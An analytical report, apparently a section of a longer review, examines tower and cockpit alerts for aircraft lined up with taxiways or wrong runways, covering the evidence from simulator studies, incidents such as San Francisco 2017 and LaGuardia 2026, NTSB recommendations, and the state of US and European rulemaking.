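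The controllers had some reason to stay silent. Inside one mile the crew is busy, and an unexpected order could lead to a badly flown go-around. If the surface ahead is an empty runway, landing may well be safest. But the controller can permit that by clearing the aircraft to land on that runway, which requires no manoeuvre from the crew. If the controller says nothing, the pilot also may not know that a truck is about to cross the parallel runway, or that a departing aircraft has just been cleared to enter it.

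An alarm with a mandatory response may help controllers who hesitate, because they don't have to decide what to do. The FAA's review could not test this, because airports were only starting to get ATAP at the time.

Pilots can also be reluctant to break off a landing. AIN (2026) reported that the UK's aviation regulator was concerned about a rise in unstable approaches that continued to a landing. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is outside set limits, such as those for speed or rate of descent, at a height where it should have settled. Airlines generally require a go-around then. A crew that continues despite a problem it can see on its own instruments might also continue after an alert, though a taxiway ahead is a much clearer reason to go around.

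### Alerting the pilots directly

A cockpit alert warns the pilots directly, so no controller has to react to an alarm and then radio them. In the one-mile case above, those two steps take five of the six seconds left after the alarm. A radio call can also fail if someone else is transmitting on the frequency. The NTSB has long recommended direct warnings to pilots, and the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee described them as an efficient way to reach the people who can act immediately. The committee made a similar argument for cockpit collision alerts, which would shorten the delay between a controller's alarm and the pilot's reaction.

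The main counterargument is that a late cockpit alert reaches the crew at one of the busiest moments of the flight. SmartRunway's caution sounds at about the height where pilots on many instrument approaches decide whether to land, and automated height callouts may be sounding at the same time. The committee wanted designers to work out how runway alerts relate to the terrain and airborne collision warnings already in the cockpit. It was also concerned about redundant messages and whether crews would interpret spoken alerts correctly at critical times.

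Pilots and airlines had reported problems with the existing systems, including the volume, timing and wording of alerts. For example, US phraseology sometimes differs from the international standard, so a message that is natural to one crew may be less familiar to another. The committee concluded that airlines should be able to configure the alerts for their own aircraft and operations. However, pilots who change employer may then find that the same equipment behaves differently.

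These concerns justify careful design, but they are weak reasons to rely on the tower alone. An urgent radio call also interrupts a busy crew, and in the one-mile case it comes when the aircraft is lower.

### "Go around" or "caution taxiway"

A directive alert tells the crew what to do, as in "Go around". An informative alert names the problem, as in "Caution taxiway", and leaves the response to the crew. A controller's call can both name the problem and tell the crew what to do.

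Moertl and McGarry, researchers at the non-profit MITRE Corporation, compared the two kinds in a study funded by the FAA's runway safety office. They tested traffic alerts, an early form of SURF-IA, so no crew in the study was lined up with the wrong surface. The hazards were other aircraft, such as one moving onto the runway ahead or one failing to clear it.

The 24 participants were airline pilots with an average of 11,000 flight hours. They flew as two-pilot crews in a fixed simulator resembling a large transport aircraft. After two practice runs, each crew flew eight scenarios with directive alerts and eight with informative ones. The simulated visibility was too poor for the pilots to see the conflicting aircraft through the window. The researchers counted a response, such as abandoning the take-off, going around or leaving the runway, as effective if it removed the hazard.

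| Measure | Directive alerts | Informative alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Effective responses | 60 of 60 | 53 of 59 |
| Average response time, all scenarios | 3.7 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Average response time, departures | 2.9 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

The researchers discarded one informative trial because the alert made no sound. The differences in effective responses and departure times were statistically significant, but the difference in overall response time was not. On arrivals, the researchers found no difference in response time between the two kinds of alert.

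Four of the six failures happened during take-off. The crews knew about the aircraft ahead but carried on, because they did not want to brake hard from high speed. Two of these crews thought they had too little runway left to stop. In the fifth case, a pilot on final approach blamed the alert on a nearby aircraft that had not caused it. In the sixth, a crew that had just landed did not realise that the threat was an aircraft approaching from behind, and stopped on the runway. Inexperience with the alerts does not seem to explain the failures, since three of them happened in the second half of the simulation.

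The study is good evidence that a directive alert helps when the crew has little time or the right response is not obvious. It is weaker evidence about landings, because only one failure involved an aircraft still on approach. Even if the 60 trials had been independent, the perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent. They were not fully independent, because the same 12 crews flew all of them. The response times may also be shorter than in airline service, because pilots in a simulator study expect alerts, while an airline pilot may go years without one.

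The response to a taxiway approach is nearly always to go around, so a directive message seems appropriate. Pilots already receive such messages during landing. The committee lists "Go Around" as an example of what a runway overrun system announces when it predicts that the aircraft cannot stop in time.

Its examples for taxiway approaches are "Caution Taxiway" and "Not A Runway". The second is closer to what SmartRunway tests. If a new runway is missing from the database, a "Go around" alert would send a crew away from a correct landing, while "Not A Runway" might prompt the pilots to look ahead and see that it is a runway.

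The MITRE study gives little reason to expect crews to check an alert before acting on it. In its final scenario, a false alert sounded after the crew had begun to take off, with visibility good enough to see that the runway was clear. All but two crews abandoned the take-off, and the researchers found no sign that informative alerts made a false alarm easier to recognise. They suggested that crews under time pressure cannot search thoroughly for confirmation. A crew at 250 feet is under similar pressure, so a false "Caution taxiway" might cause nearly as many go-arounds as a false order to go around.

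The case for an informative message is stronger in a wrong-runway approach. Depending on the aircraft's height and the traffic, the best response may be to move across to the correct runway, go around, or ask the controller for clearance to land on the runway ahead. An alert based only on the two runway names cannot determine which response is best.

### Early alerts and nuisance alerts

An early alert gives everyone more time to respond, but it also interrupts pilots who were about to correct themselves. According to CAST's *Air Traffic Control Policies and Procedures* (2022), someone has typically caught misalignments soon enough to prevent harm. Suppose 100 pilots are lined up with a taxiway three miles out, and 90 of them notice by one mile. An alert at three miles would interrupt all 100, while an alert at one mile would interrupt only the ten who needed it but give them a third of the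 time to respond.

In the tower, each of those 90 early alarms would also require a go-around. A go-around burns extra fuel, delays the flight and adds work for the controllers, who have to fit the aircraft back among the other arrivals. It is a standard manoeuvre but carries some risk, especially if the crew did not expect it.

An alerting system can ease the trade-off by giving a mild message first and an urgent one later. Honeywell's cockpit products roughly follow this pattern, with the routine runway callout first and the taxiway caution closer to the ground. The published rules for US towers include no mild first stage for taxiway approaches, although a controller who notices the error before the alarm sounds can ask the pilot to verify the alignment.

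Nuisance alerts are most harmful if they lead people to stop responding to alerts. The committee warned that pilots' willingness to accept and act on alerts depends partly on preventing nuisance alerts. Nearly every crew in the false-alert trial obeyed, but they had just flown 16 scenarios in which the system had given them no reason to doubt it. The trial did not test pilots who had heard "Caution taxiway" on several correct landings. Those pilots might respond more slowly, and an airline that received enough complaints might have the function switched off.

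Every taxiway warning requires a go-around, so controllers cannot ignore one even after a run of nuisance alarms. Nuisance alarms are more likely to create pressure to change the alert settings, as with the helicopter alerts at Honolulu. In January, the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2026) added guidance for facilities that have ARV enabled or inhibited, so staff can evidently turn it off.

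## Recorded saves and misses

In March 2023, the FAA credited ATAP with helping to prevent more than 50 taxiway landings since Seattle began using it in 2018. Axios reported that figure and eight ATAP alerts so far that year. Giovanni Dipierro, a former manager of the FAA's runway safety group, told Epstein that controllers had ordered go-arounds for aircraft ranging in size from a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, to a Boeing 757.

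This is the best public evidence that a wrong-surface alert works in service, but the FAA published it without most of the numbers needed to check it. Later totals are hard to find, and ARV has no comparable record. The FAA reports that ARV was running at 77 airports on 30 January 2025, but not how many alerts it had given or how many approaches controllers had corrected because of them.

ATAP spread from one airport to 43 over the period in which the FAA counted 50 prevented landings. Twelve airports had it by November 2020, and 41 had it by the time of NBAA (2022), an article from the US business aviation association. If installations rose steadily between those dates, the airports had about 90 years of ATAP operation combined, or about one prevented landing per airport every 22 months.

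In early 2023, 43 airports had eight alerts in about 67 days, or 7.9 airport-years. That is an average of roughly one alert per airport per year, nearly twice the rate of prevented landings. The FAA may count only some alerts as prevented landings, but chance could also explain the difference. At the rate of prevented landings, 7.9 airport-years would produce 4.4 events on average, and eight or more about 8 percent of the time.

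### Crews who would have gone around anyway

Controllers must order a go-around after every ATAP alert, so the go-around alone doesn't show whether the crew would have noticed the mistake in time or landed on the wrong surface. The FAA's phrase "helped prevent" allows for this uncertainty better than Epstein's statement that the system "has prevented" the landings.

Some crews notice the error in time. On 29 November 2017, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737 approaching Atlanta lined up with an occupied taxiway. Its pilots went around at decision height and did not fly over the aircraft on the taxiway, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Investigating Approaching Airliner Lining Up With Taxiway at Atlanta* (2017). No airport had ATAP at the time.

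The Gulfstream crew at Philadelphia in August 2018 began their go-around much later, about 0.1 miles from the end of the taxiway, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Business Jet Lined Up with Occupied Taxiway* (2018). A jet at 140 knots covers that distance in a little over two seconds. The Gulfstream came within about 200 feet of the first aircraft in the queue. It was 8:50 p.m., and two sets of lights that help pilots find and approach runway 35 were out of service. The Foundation credits the pilot with the go-around and mentions no alert.

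If ATAP had sounded in both cases, the FAA could have counted two more prevented landings, although neither crew needed an alert to avoid landing.

Controllers also catch some of these errors unaided. FAA (2020), the agency's report to Congress on runway safety, describes two misalignments at San Francisco after the 2017 Air Canada near-landing, both of which controllers identified and corrected. The report did not list San Francisco among the airports with ATAP.

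Most of the 50 crews would probably have corrected themselves without the alert, or a controller would have noticed. If all of them would have landed on a taxiway, the same rate of one per airport every 22 months would have meant about 24 taxiway landings a year at the 43 airports before ATAP. About four of those would have been airline or charter flights, if general aviation had the same 83 percent share as in the FAA's wider count. Axios lists only three notable airline landings on taxiways between 2006 and 2015, about one every three years. The list isn't complete and may omit charter flights, but a jet landing on a taxiway at a major airport is hard to overlook.

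An alert can still help a crew that would have gone around without it, if it prompts them to do so earlier. A go-around from 1,000 feet is routine, while the one at Philadelphia put a jet within 200 feet of an occupied aircraft. Emily Banuelos, who led the FAA team behind the taxiway alert, says in Service to America Medals' *Emily Banuelos and the Taxiway Tango Tiger Team*, a profile for a public service award, that the alerts have "increased safety margins for aircraft". The evidence supports that claim better than it supports the headline total of 50 prevented landings.

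### The missing denominators

An outsider needs to know how often an alerting system gives false alarms and misses real events to judge it. The FAA's announcement gives only part of this information.

| Quantity | What it would reveal | Figure announced in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiway landings prevented | The benefit, if the FAA explained how it decides | More than 50 since 2018 |
| All alerts | How often controllers have to respond | Eight, for early 2023 only |
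| Nuisance and false alerts | The share of go-arounds that were unnecessary | None |
| Taxiway approaches with no alert | The share of errors that ATAP misses | None |
| Arrivals tracked | The rate of each of the above per flight | None |

The eight alerts limit how common nuisance alerts could have been. Assuming the 43 airports averaged 400 arrivals a day each, they handled about 1.15 million arrivals in those 67 days. Even if all eight alerts were unnecessary, ATAP would have produced a nuisance alert for fewer than one arrival in 100,000. This holds only if the FAA counted every alarm. The agency may have left out known nuisance alarms, such as those for helicopters at Honolulu, and targets that staff have excluded from the safety logic produce no alarms.

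Misses are harder to limit in this way. If an aircraft landed on a taxiway at an airport with ATAP and no alarm sounded, investigators would discover the miss. But if a pilot lines up with a taxiway, gets no alert and moves across to the runway a mile out, the tower may have no reason to record anything, and the pilot may not file a report. Any count of misses based on reports would therefore be too low.

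The FAA could settle much of this without new equipment by analyzing recorded tracks. It could estimate how many crews correct themselves by taking tracks from before an airport had ATAP, finding every arrival that met the alert conditions, and counting how many of those aircraft landed on the taxiway. It could also run looser alert conditions over recent tracks to find approaches that ATAP missed.

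Congress had asked the FAA to describe its work on metrics for judging runway safety measures. In its 2020 reply, the FAA acknowledged that it could not directly measure the effectiveness of every one. As an example of one it could measure, it cited a programme of construction work at airports with repeated runway incursions and reported 28 completed projects. It gave no metric for taxiway alerts.

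### Seattle, 2015

On 19 December 2015, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-900ER with 153 people aboard landed on taxiway T at Seattle. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, neither the crew nor the controller noticed the mistake until after the landing.

The crew had clearance to land on runway 16R. The centre of the three parallel runways, 16C, had just opened, and the controller offered it to them about five miles out. They accepted, and the captain lined up by eye with what he thought was 16C. Taxiway T was wet and reflecting the morning sun, while 16L and the terminal were in shadow. The captain said afterwards that because 16L was hard to see, 16C could be mistaken for the left runway and taxiway T for the middle one.

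One cockpit instrument did show the error. The first officer had retuned the captain's instrument landing system to 16C, the correct runway, and it showed the aircraft at the correct height but off to one side. He was puzzled and mentioned it casually, but gave it no further attention because the aircraft looked lined up. This cross-check was independent of satellite navigation, and it failed only because the two pilots, looking out of the window, trusted the pavement in front of them more than a small deviation on a display.

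According to AviTrader's *Alaska Airlines equips fleet with Runway Awareness Technology*, Alaska planned to be the first major US passenger airline to put RAAS, a cockpit runway alert system, in its whole fleet, and its pilots had spent three years helping to develop and test it. The announcement describes a warning for crews who start to take off from a taxiway but doesn't mention one for crews about to land on a taxiway.

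It is therefore uncertain whether the Seattle aircraft could give a taxiway-landing caution. The aircraft was built in 2015, six years after Honeywell's later software added the caution, so the airline could have had it. But the airline may have bought only the original RAAS callouts or left the caution switched off. The NTSB mentions neither RAAS nor any alert in its report.

If the function was present and enabled, the caution would not have sounded if taxiway T was close enough to a runway for the aircraft to count as aligned with that runway, which may have been the case. The caution may instead have sounded and the crew carried on, but this seems unlikely because the investigators recorded a casual remark about an instrument reading and would probably also have recorded a voice repeating "Caution taxiway".

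The tower alert might have done better, since the crew made the mistake early. If the aircraft was lined up with the taxiway by four nautical miles out and the alert region extended that far, an ATAP alarm under the Honolulu settings would have sounded about 83 seconds before the aircraft reached the threshold. The offer of a new runway inside five miles could also have caused problems for any system that relied on the intended runway, but not for the taxiway test, which doesn't use that information.

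### San Francisco, 2017

Before going around, the Air Canada crew at San Francisco saw something odd on what they took to be runway 28R and asked the tower about traffic on the runway. According to an FAA safety alert, the controller confirmed their landing clearance and told them the runway was clear. Runway 28R was clear, but the jet was heading for taxiway C. The controller had checked the runway but not the aircraft's alignment with it.

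A crew member on one of the waiting airliners then said over the radio that the approaching jet was "on the taxiway". The first officer called for a go-around because he could not make sense of what he was seeing, and the captain began one at the same moment. The controller ordered a go-around two seconds later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The jet came down to 60 feet over the second aircraft in the queue and had climbed to only 200 feet when it passed over the third. Both pilots told investigators they had not seen any aircraft on the taxiway.

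The gap in ASSC coverage hid the jet from the tower display late in the approach. One controller was working several positions and did not notice the misalignment, according to FLYING's *Close Call at San Francisco Airport was Closer than Anyone Thought*.

In its report to Congress, the FAA described four changes at the airport besides the wider ASSC coverage:

- Runway construction now starts later in the evening, after most arrivals have landed.
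- Controllers must assign precision instrument approaches at night when a runway is closed.
- Evening-shift controllers stay on for longer.
- The tower has changed the time at which night staff may start combining positions.

FLYING describes the staffing change as a ban on combining positions, but the FAA's wording suggests a restriction on when staff may do it.

The FAA found no comparable event at San Francisco after these changes, only the two misalignments that controllers corrected. The changes took effect together, and such events are very rare at any single airport, so three years without a repeat is weak evidence that any one change worked. The instrument-approach rule probably does the most to prevent crews from lining up with the wrong surface, because it gives them guidance to the correct runway in the conditions that misled the Air Canada pilots. The larger display area helps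 only after a crew has made that error.

ATAP could have sounded an alarm before the jet disappeared from the display. The jet was lined up with the taxiway from three miles out, so a 20-second test starting there would have triggered the alarm at a little over two miles, while the jet was still being tracked. If the alert region had covered only the last mile, the gap in coverage would have kept the test from working.

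A SmartRunway taxiway caution could also have helped. The jet was about 500 feet right of the runway, outside both envelopes in Honeywell's patent. A caution at 250 feet would have sounded about 16 seconds before the jet reached its lowest point.

### The record for cockpit alerts

Documented cases of a cockpit alert stopping a taxiway landing are hard to find. When a crew goes around after a caution at 250 feet, there is no damage and often nothing for an accident board to investigate. The crew may file a confidential report, and the airline may keep its flight data private. Investigators are more likely to examine failures that end on a taxiway, so the public record probably makes cockpit alerts look less effective than they are.

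ATAP has more than 50 recorded saves and cockpit alerts have none, but this isn't a fair comparison of the two technologies because the difference partly reflects who keeps the records. Tower saves are easier to count because the alarm goes off in an FAA building and the controller has to respond by radio.

Even in well-publicised errors, the role of the cockpit alert is often unclear. On 20 March 2025, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 began its take-off roll on a taxiway at Orlando. An air traffic controller cancelled its take-off clearance, according to an FAA statement in AeroInside's *Southwest B738 at Orlando on Mar 20th 2025*. Honeywell lists Southwest as a user of some of its runway-alerting products, and RAAS has an alert for take-offs from taxiways. In its statement, the FAA didn't mention whether one sounded. Orlando had ATAP by 2020, but it checks only arrivals, so the controller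 had to notice the jet some other way.

In one of the 50 accounts in NASA's *Pilot / Controller Communications* (2022), a Boeing 737 MAX crew complained that the runway alert had drowned out their taxi instructions. This is a single complaint about an alert on the ground, but an alert that masks a controller's instruction could do more harm on final approach, where the instruction might be to go around.

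### A false alarm at O'Hare

Tower alerts have also failed. *ORD ASDE Reliability Concerns* (Hooey, 2026) relays a controller's report of an event at Chicago O'Hare that January. Hooey directs NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and controllers. An aircraft was arriving on runway 28C when the surface radar produced a second target in the same position. The safety logic treated the duplicate as a conflict and raised a go-around alert. The arriving aircraft's label then showed only a transponder code, as did the labels of several aircraft waiting for gates.

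The false alert warned of a runway conflict and did not come from ATAP, but ATAP relies on the same tracking. Gertz and Grappel found false and split tracks at Dallas/Fort Worth two decades earlier, and the O'Hare report suggests that duplicate targets are still a problem.

The controller also complained of frozen displays and random resets, and feared that colleagues would stop trusting the system and treat its safety logic as "just another annoying alert to ignore", like the conflict alert on the terminal radar display. NASA passes on such reports without verifying them, and one controller's account isn't enough to establish how often O'Hare's system fails. But the comparison with the conflict alert suggests that at least some controllers already ignore a safety alert that sounds too often.

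### LaGuardia, 2026

The worst recent failure of ASDE-X to give an alert was on 22 March 2026, when a regional jet landing on runway 4 at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that the tower had cleared to cross, killing both pilots. The jet was on the correct runway, so no alignment test could have helped.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) attributes the lack of an alert to poor tracking. Seven emergency vehicles without transponders were waiting close together on a taxiway. Their radar targets kept merging and separating, so ASDE-X could not establish reliable tracks and displayed two targets instead of seven. Without a track for the truck to compare with the jet's path, the safety logic predicted no collision.

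ASDE-X did automatically switch on the red runway entrance lights at the crossing, and they stayed on until around when the truck reached the edge of the runway, about three seconds before impact. The lights needed only the jet's track, while the collision alert also needed the truck's. ATAP needs only the arriving aircraft's track, so untracked vehicles on the ground should not stop it from working.

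An alert might not have prevented the collision. The controller cleared the truck to cross about 20 seconds before impact and was telling it to stop within about eight seconds, so an alert could have gained about eight seconds at most. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said investigators needed to do more work on this question, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). She also called for transponders to be standard on airport vehicles. The FAA had urged airports to fit them the previous May.

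### What the FAA told Congress about requiring RAAS

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to review the benefits and risks of requiring runway awareness and advisory systems in turbine-powered aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 19,000 pounds. The FAA replied in November 2020 that it was still evaluating this. It predicted that the systems, combined with several other safety measures, would reduce wrong-surface landings by 7 percent in general aviation and 6 percent in commercial aviation. It also called the available advisory systems "extremely cost-prohibitive".

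The predicted benefit is small, and the share due to the alerts alone must be smaller if the other measures have any effect. The FAA did not explain how it arrived at the percentages. They may be low because many airlines already had the systems, so a requirement would add little, or because RAAS gives only a routine callout for wrong-runway landings, which are more common than taxiway landings. The general aviation figure is odd, because most private aircraft weigh far less than 19,000 pounds and a requirement of this kind would not apply to them.

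A percentage of landings also counts a light aircraft landing on an empty parallel runway the same as an airliner landing on a crowded taxiway. If the alerts mainly prevent landings like the airliner's, a 6 percent reduction could reduce the danger by much more than 6 percent. The FAA did not break down the results by severity.

The FAA reported that 89 percent of US airlines and 33 percent of charter and commuter operators had authorisation for runway awareness and advisory systems. These are percentages of companies, not aircraft, and an authorised airline may not have switched the function on. The FAA also counted tablet apps as runway awareness systems, though an app that shows the aircraft on a map may not give alerts.

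Honeywell gave a very different account in *America's Runway Safety Requires Urgent Action by Congress, FAA and Industry*. The company said that most newer Boeing and Airbus aircraft already have the RAAS software installed, but only a few airlines use it. The two accounts can both be true if many airlines have permission to use a function they have not paid to activate.

The FAA's and Honeywell's accounts are harder to reconcile on cost. RAAS is a software upgrade to a computer that airliners already carry, so the FAA's description of it as "extremely cost-prohibitive" is hard to accept for newer aircraft without a price. Older aircraft might need new hardware, and every airline would have to train its pilots and keep the runway database current. Honeywell sells RAAS and so has an interest in making it sound easy to adopt, but the FAA gave Congress no cost figure to compare with the company's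 account.

The FAA also addressed only one of the risks that Congress had asked about, the financial burden on airlines and their passengers. It did not discuss false cautions from outdated runway data, nuisance alerts, or messages that interrupt a crew close to the ground.

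## Rules on fitting cockpit alerts

No US rule requires airliners to carry an alert for wrong-surface approaches, although Honeywell introduced RAAS in 2004. Each airline decides whether to buy the function and which of its messages to switch on.

At Pittsburgh on 21 June 2022, a United Airlines crew cleared to land on runway 28C landed on 28L instead. None of the 174 people aboard were hurt. The aircraft had RAAS, but the airline had not selected the callout that names the runway ahead during an approach, according to the NTSB's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Aviation Safety, Operations, and Innovation*. If the airline had selected it, the crew should have heard "Approaching two-eight left", provided they lined up with the runway above 300 feet.

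### Why most airliners lack the alerts

The available figures for the world fleet come from Honeywell. Kress (2026), in *Honeywell Aerospace runway safety technology selected by Aeromexico*, reports that more than 6,000 commercial aircraft, roughly a quarter of the fleet, have RAAS, SmartRunway or SmartLanding. AIN reported a Honeywell figure of about 5,000 for SmartRunway and SmartLanding alone. If the two counts date from about the same time, some 1,000 aircraft have only the original RAAS, which has no taxiway-landing caution.

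Neither count includes other makers' systems or shows which messages an airline has switched on. The Pittsburgh aircraft would presumably count as equipped. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee found no defined baseline for the equipment aircraft carry, and asked the FAA to work with industry on a better assessment.

Cost is part of the explanation. CAST's *Aircraft-Based Technologies* (2022) estimates $50,000 per aircraft for advisory and alerting technology, or $5 million for a fleet of 100. That is a serious expense, but at that price the FAA's phrase "extremely cost-prohibitive" is hard to defend for airliners.

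The alerts are easiest to fit on aircraft that already have a suitable computer. By June 2025, Southwest had activated SmartRunway and SmartLanding on more than 700 aircraft, over a tenth of Honeywell's total. FlightGlobal reported that the software builds on EGPWS units the aircraft already carried. Older aircraft may need new hardware to run the software.

CAST encouraged airlines to install the technology, but the action it tracked was for each airline to assess its fleet and decide what to fit, so an airline that considered the options and chose none would have complied. CAST closed the action in December 2022.

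The FAA, meanwhile, concentrated on technology for the tower. When it reviewed systems that could detect wrong-surface alignment, it listed three, all of which alert controllers. Jim Currier, who runs Honeywell Aerospace, complained that the agency had "focused overwhelmingly" on tower technology. Currier has a commercial interest because Honeywell sells cockpit equipment, but the FAA's list supports his complaint.

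### The safety board's two recommendations

The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but it cannot make rules. After an Air Canada flight nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway, the NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA about cockpit alerts. They came out of a September 2018 meeting, which is summarised in the NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759, Airbus A320-211, C-FKCK, San Francisco, California* (2018).

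Recommendation A-18-25 asks the FAA to require a system that alerts pilots when the aircraft is not aligned with a runway surface. The requirement would apply to aeroplanes landing at the primary airports in Class B and Class C airspace, the controlled airspace around the country's busier airports. Suitable products already existed.

Under Recommendation A-18-26, the FAA would work with manufacturers to develop technology that gives an alert when an aircraft is not aligned with the *intended* runway. The FAA would then require the technology at certain airports.

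| Situation | Alert under A-18-25 | Alert under A-18-26 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2017: cleared for 28R, lined up with a taxiway | Yes | Yes |
| Tulsa, 2022: cleared for 18L, landed on 18R | No | Yes |
| Pittsburgh, 2022: cleared for 28C, landed on 28L | No | Yes |
| Correct approach after a runway change that nobody entered | No | Yes, falsely |

The table assumes that the system works and, in the first three cases, that the crew entered the right runway. An intended-runway alert would also catch taxiway approaches, because a taxiway is almost never the intended surface. The FAA could act on A-18-25 sooner, but the alert it calls for would not warn of wrong-runway approaches.

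Products that meet A-18-26 are still hard to find. CAST's definition of alerting technology includes alerts for alignment with a runway other than the one in the flight management computer, but none of the products on its list has that function. They check for taxiways, short runways or traffic. For example, Pro Line Fusion, a cockpit system from Collins Aerospace, can alert a crew lined up with something other than a runway.

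Both recommendations cover light aircraft as well as airliners. NTSB board member Bruce Landsberg tried to limit a finding on the equipment to large aircraft but met objections, according to AIN's *NTSB Seeks Runway Alert Equipment on All Aircraft* (2018).

Both were still open six years later. By then the board had closed A-18-27, a companion recommendation for a taxiway-landing alert in the tower.

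### The 2024 advisory report

In September 2023 the FAA seemed ready to write a rule. Boulter (2023), the agency's associate administrator for aviation safety, told the committee's industry chairs that he wanted recommendations on "how to require" cockpit alerts. He named three situations: the aircraft is lined up with a surface that is not a runway, it is lined up with the wrong runway, or the runway is too short.

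After further discussion with the FAA, the committee's leaders loosened the task. They asked a subgroup for recommendations on technologies to reduce runway safety events, which "may include" alerts for those situations. The subgroup started work in January 2024 with a target of June, and reported on 8 August. Its members came from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and the FAA, among others.

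The subgroup agreed that the FAA should require the alerting functions on newly built large aeroplanes for US airlines. Manufacturers already offered runway alerting as an option on every aircraft in production. The subgroup left the starting date "TBD" and suggested that, in the meantime, the FAA publish guidance and encourage airlines to fit the equipment.

The subgroup could not agree on whether to require retrofits for aircraft already in service. The NTSB and some members wanted a mandate; the report does not name the members who opposed it. All members accepted that safety improves when an airline installs the functions, or activates them where they are "already installed but not enabled". The subgroup therefore asked the FAA and industry to define a minimum capability for retrofits, and urged airlines to make every effort to install it on aircraft that could support it.

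A rule that applied to new aircraft alone would equip the fleet slowly. If airlines kept each aircraft for 25 years and replaced them at a steady rate, only 40 percent of the fleet would have the alerts ten years after the rule took effect.

### What counts as an alert

The subgroup also wrote that the functions "would not necessarily need to meet the definition of alerts" in 14 CFR 25.1322, the US certification rule that grades crew alerts by urgency. The alerting standards cover definitions, prioritisation, colour and performance, according to an FAA proposal to amend them.

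What a mandate achieves could depend on how this exemption is read. Under a strict reading, an alert for the incorrect surface would have to detect the mismatch and tell the crew, so the system would need the intended runway as an input. If a function only has to "notify" the crew, an airline could meet the wrong-runway part of the requirement with RAAS, using a callout designed two decades ago. RAAS would say "Approaching two-eight left" and leave the pilots to notice that they were cleared for 28C.

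There are good reasons to accept the callout. It is available now, it costs less than developing a new system, and a late runway change cannot make it wrong. The NTSB told the Senate that the callout "would have alerted" the Pittsburgh crew. But the crew still has to notice its own mistake. A mandate that accepts callouts would be worth having, but it would not fulfill recommendation A-18-26, and the FAA could close that recommendation too early if it treated the two as equivalent.

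### Objections to a mandate

The subgroup's main reservation about retrofits was cost. Some aircraft have outdated avionics and too little service life left to justify replacing them. At CAST's estimate of $50,000 per aircraft, a retrofit would cost $2,500 per remaining year for an aircraft with 20 years left, and $25,000 per year for one with two years left. New hardware could raise both figures.

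This is a good reason to exempt some aircraft, or to set a deadline late enough for the oldest to retire first, but it is a poor argument against switching on software that is already installed. The subgroup also pointed out that there may be no single device that covers all three situations, so a rule would have to allow combinations of equipment.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, objected to both NTSB recommendations. In AOPA's *Over the line*, Richard McSpadden of its safety institute called them "misguided", though he supported the other five in the San Francisco report. He argued that the two could add costs for tens of thousands of small aircraft, keep some out of certain airports, and give pilots another reason to look down at their instruments.

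McSpadden's argument about risk is stronger. General aviation accounted for most wrong-surface events, but most of the events involved no other aircraft. None had caused an accident, so eliminating them all would not have changed the accident rate. An FAA risk team that met in February 2018 rated the risk as moderate for general aviation and high for airlines. None of its 20 recommendations called for mandatory equipment in small aircraft.

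He also noted that 87 percent of the events happened at smaller facilities. The NTSB's proposal applies to primary airports in busy airspace, so it would presumably not cover many of those airports. That reduces the rule's benefit, although an aircraft fitted with the alert for one airport could also use it at others in its database.

Some of these objections have good answers. The alerts are mostly spoken, so pilots need not look away from the view outside. A clean accident record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters like the one that nearly happened at San Francisco. The NTSB told senators that action could not wait until a fatal accident forced it.

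McSpadden is still right about the smallest aircraft. Many have no terrain-warning computer that could run the software, and a light aircraft landing on an empty parallel runway puts few people in danger. His objections are weak against a rule for airlines, which is all the 2024 subgroup proposed. The subgroup suggested that the FAA consider a separate group for general aviation. Business jets, like the Gulfstream at Philadelphia, would fall between airlines and general aviation, since many are fast and heavy but do not fly for airlines.

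### Europe's rule on runway overruns

Europe requires a cockpit runway alert on new airliners, but for overruns rather than wrong-surface approaches. EASA's rule 26.205 calls for a runway overrun awareness and alerting system, which predicts when an aircraft cannot stop on the runway ahead.

The rule originally applied to new large aeroplanes entering commercial service after 1 January 2025. According to the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee, EASA proposed moving the date to 1 July 2026 to give manufacturers time to develop and certify the equipment. Both dates have passed.

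An overrun alert can help with a wrong-surface approach if the wrong runway is too short. The European rule does not require the alert to sound when a crew is lined up with a parallel runway that is long enough, and it does not require taxiway detection. Manufacturers can go further, as Honeywell does by selling overrun and taxiway alerts in the same product family. The rule shows that regulators can mandate this kind of software, but it only partly addresses misalignment.

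### US proposals and bills in late 2026

The FAA does not appear to have proposed a rule on alignment alerts since the subgroup reported. The proposals from July to mid-September 2026 in the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* concern matters such as emergency medical kits and medical standards for diabetes.

Congress has moved further on preventing collisions. On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act, a response to the collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that aircraft already required to transmit their position would also have to carry ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. ADS-B In receives the positions of other aircraft. The requirement would also apply to general aviation. Both chambers still have to pass the final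 text, which they expect to consider in a year-end package.

The published descriptions of the deal do not cover runway alignment. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) quotes Senator Maria Cantwell describing ADS-B In as a technology that "shows pilots nearby airplanes". A House bill that contributed to the agreement similarly defined collision prevention technology as equipment that receives ADS-B, makes the crew aware of surrounding traffic and gives audible alerts, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* (2026). A crew with this equipment could therefore approach an empty taxiway without getting an alert.

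The Runway SAFE-T Act, a separate Senate bill, followed the fatal collision at LaGuardia. Daleo (2026), in *Bipartisan Airport Runway Safety Bill Clears Senate Committee*, reports that the bill would improve training for airport vehicle drivers and expand surface safety technology to more airports. It left committee in September and was awaiting consideration by the full Senate. Its stated aims do not include cockpit alignment alerts.

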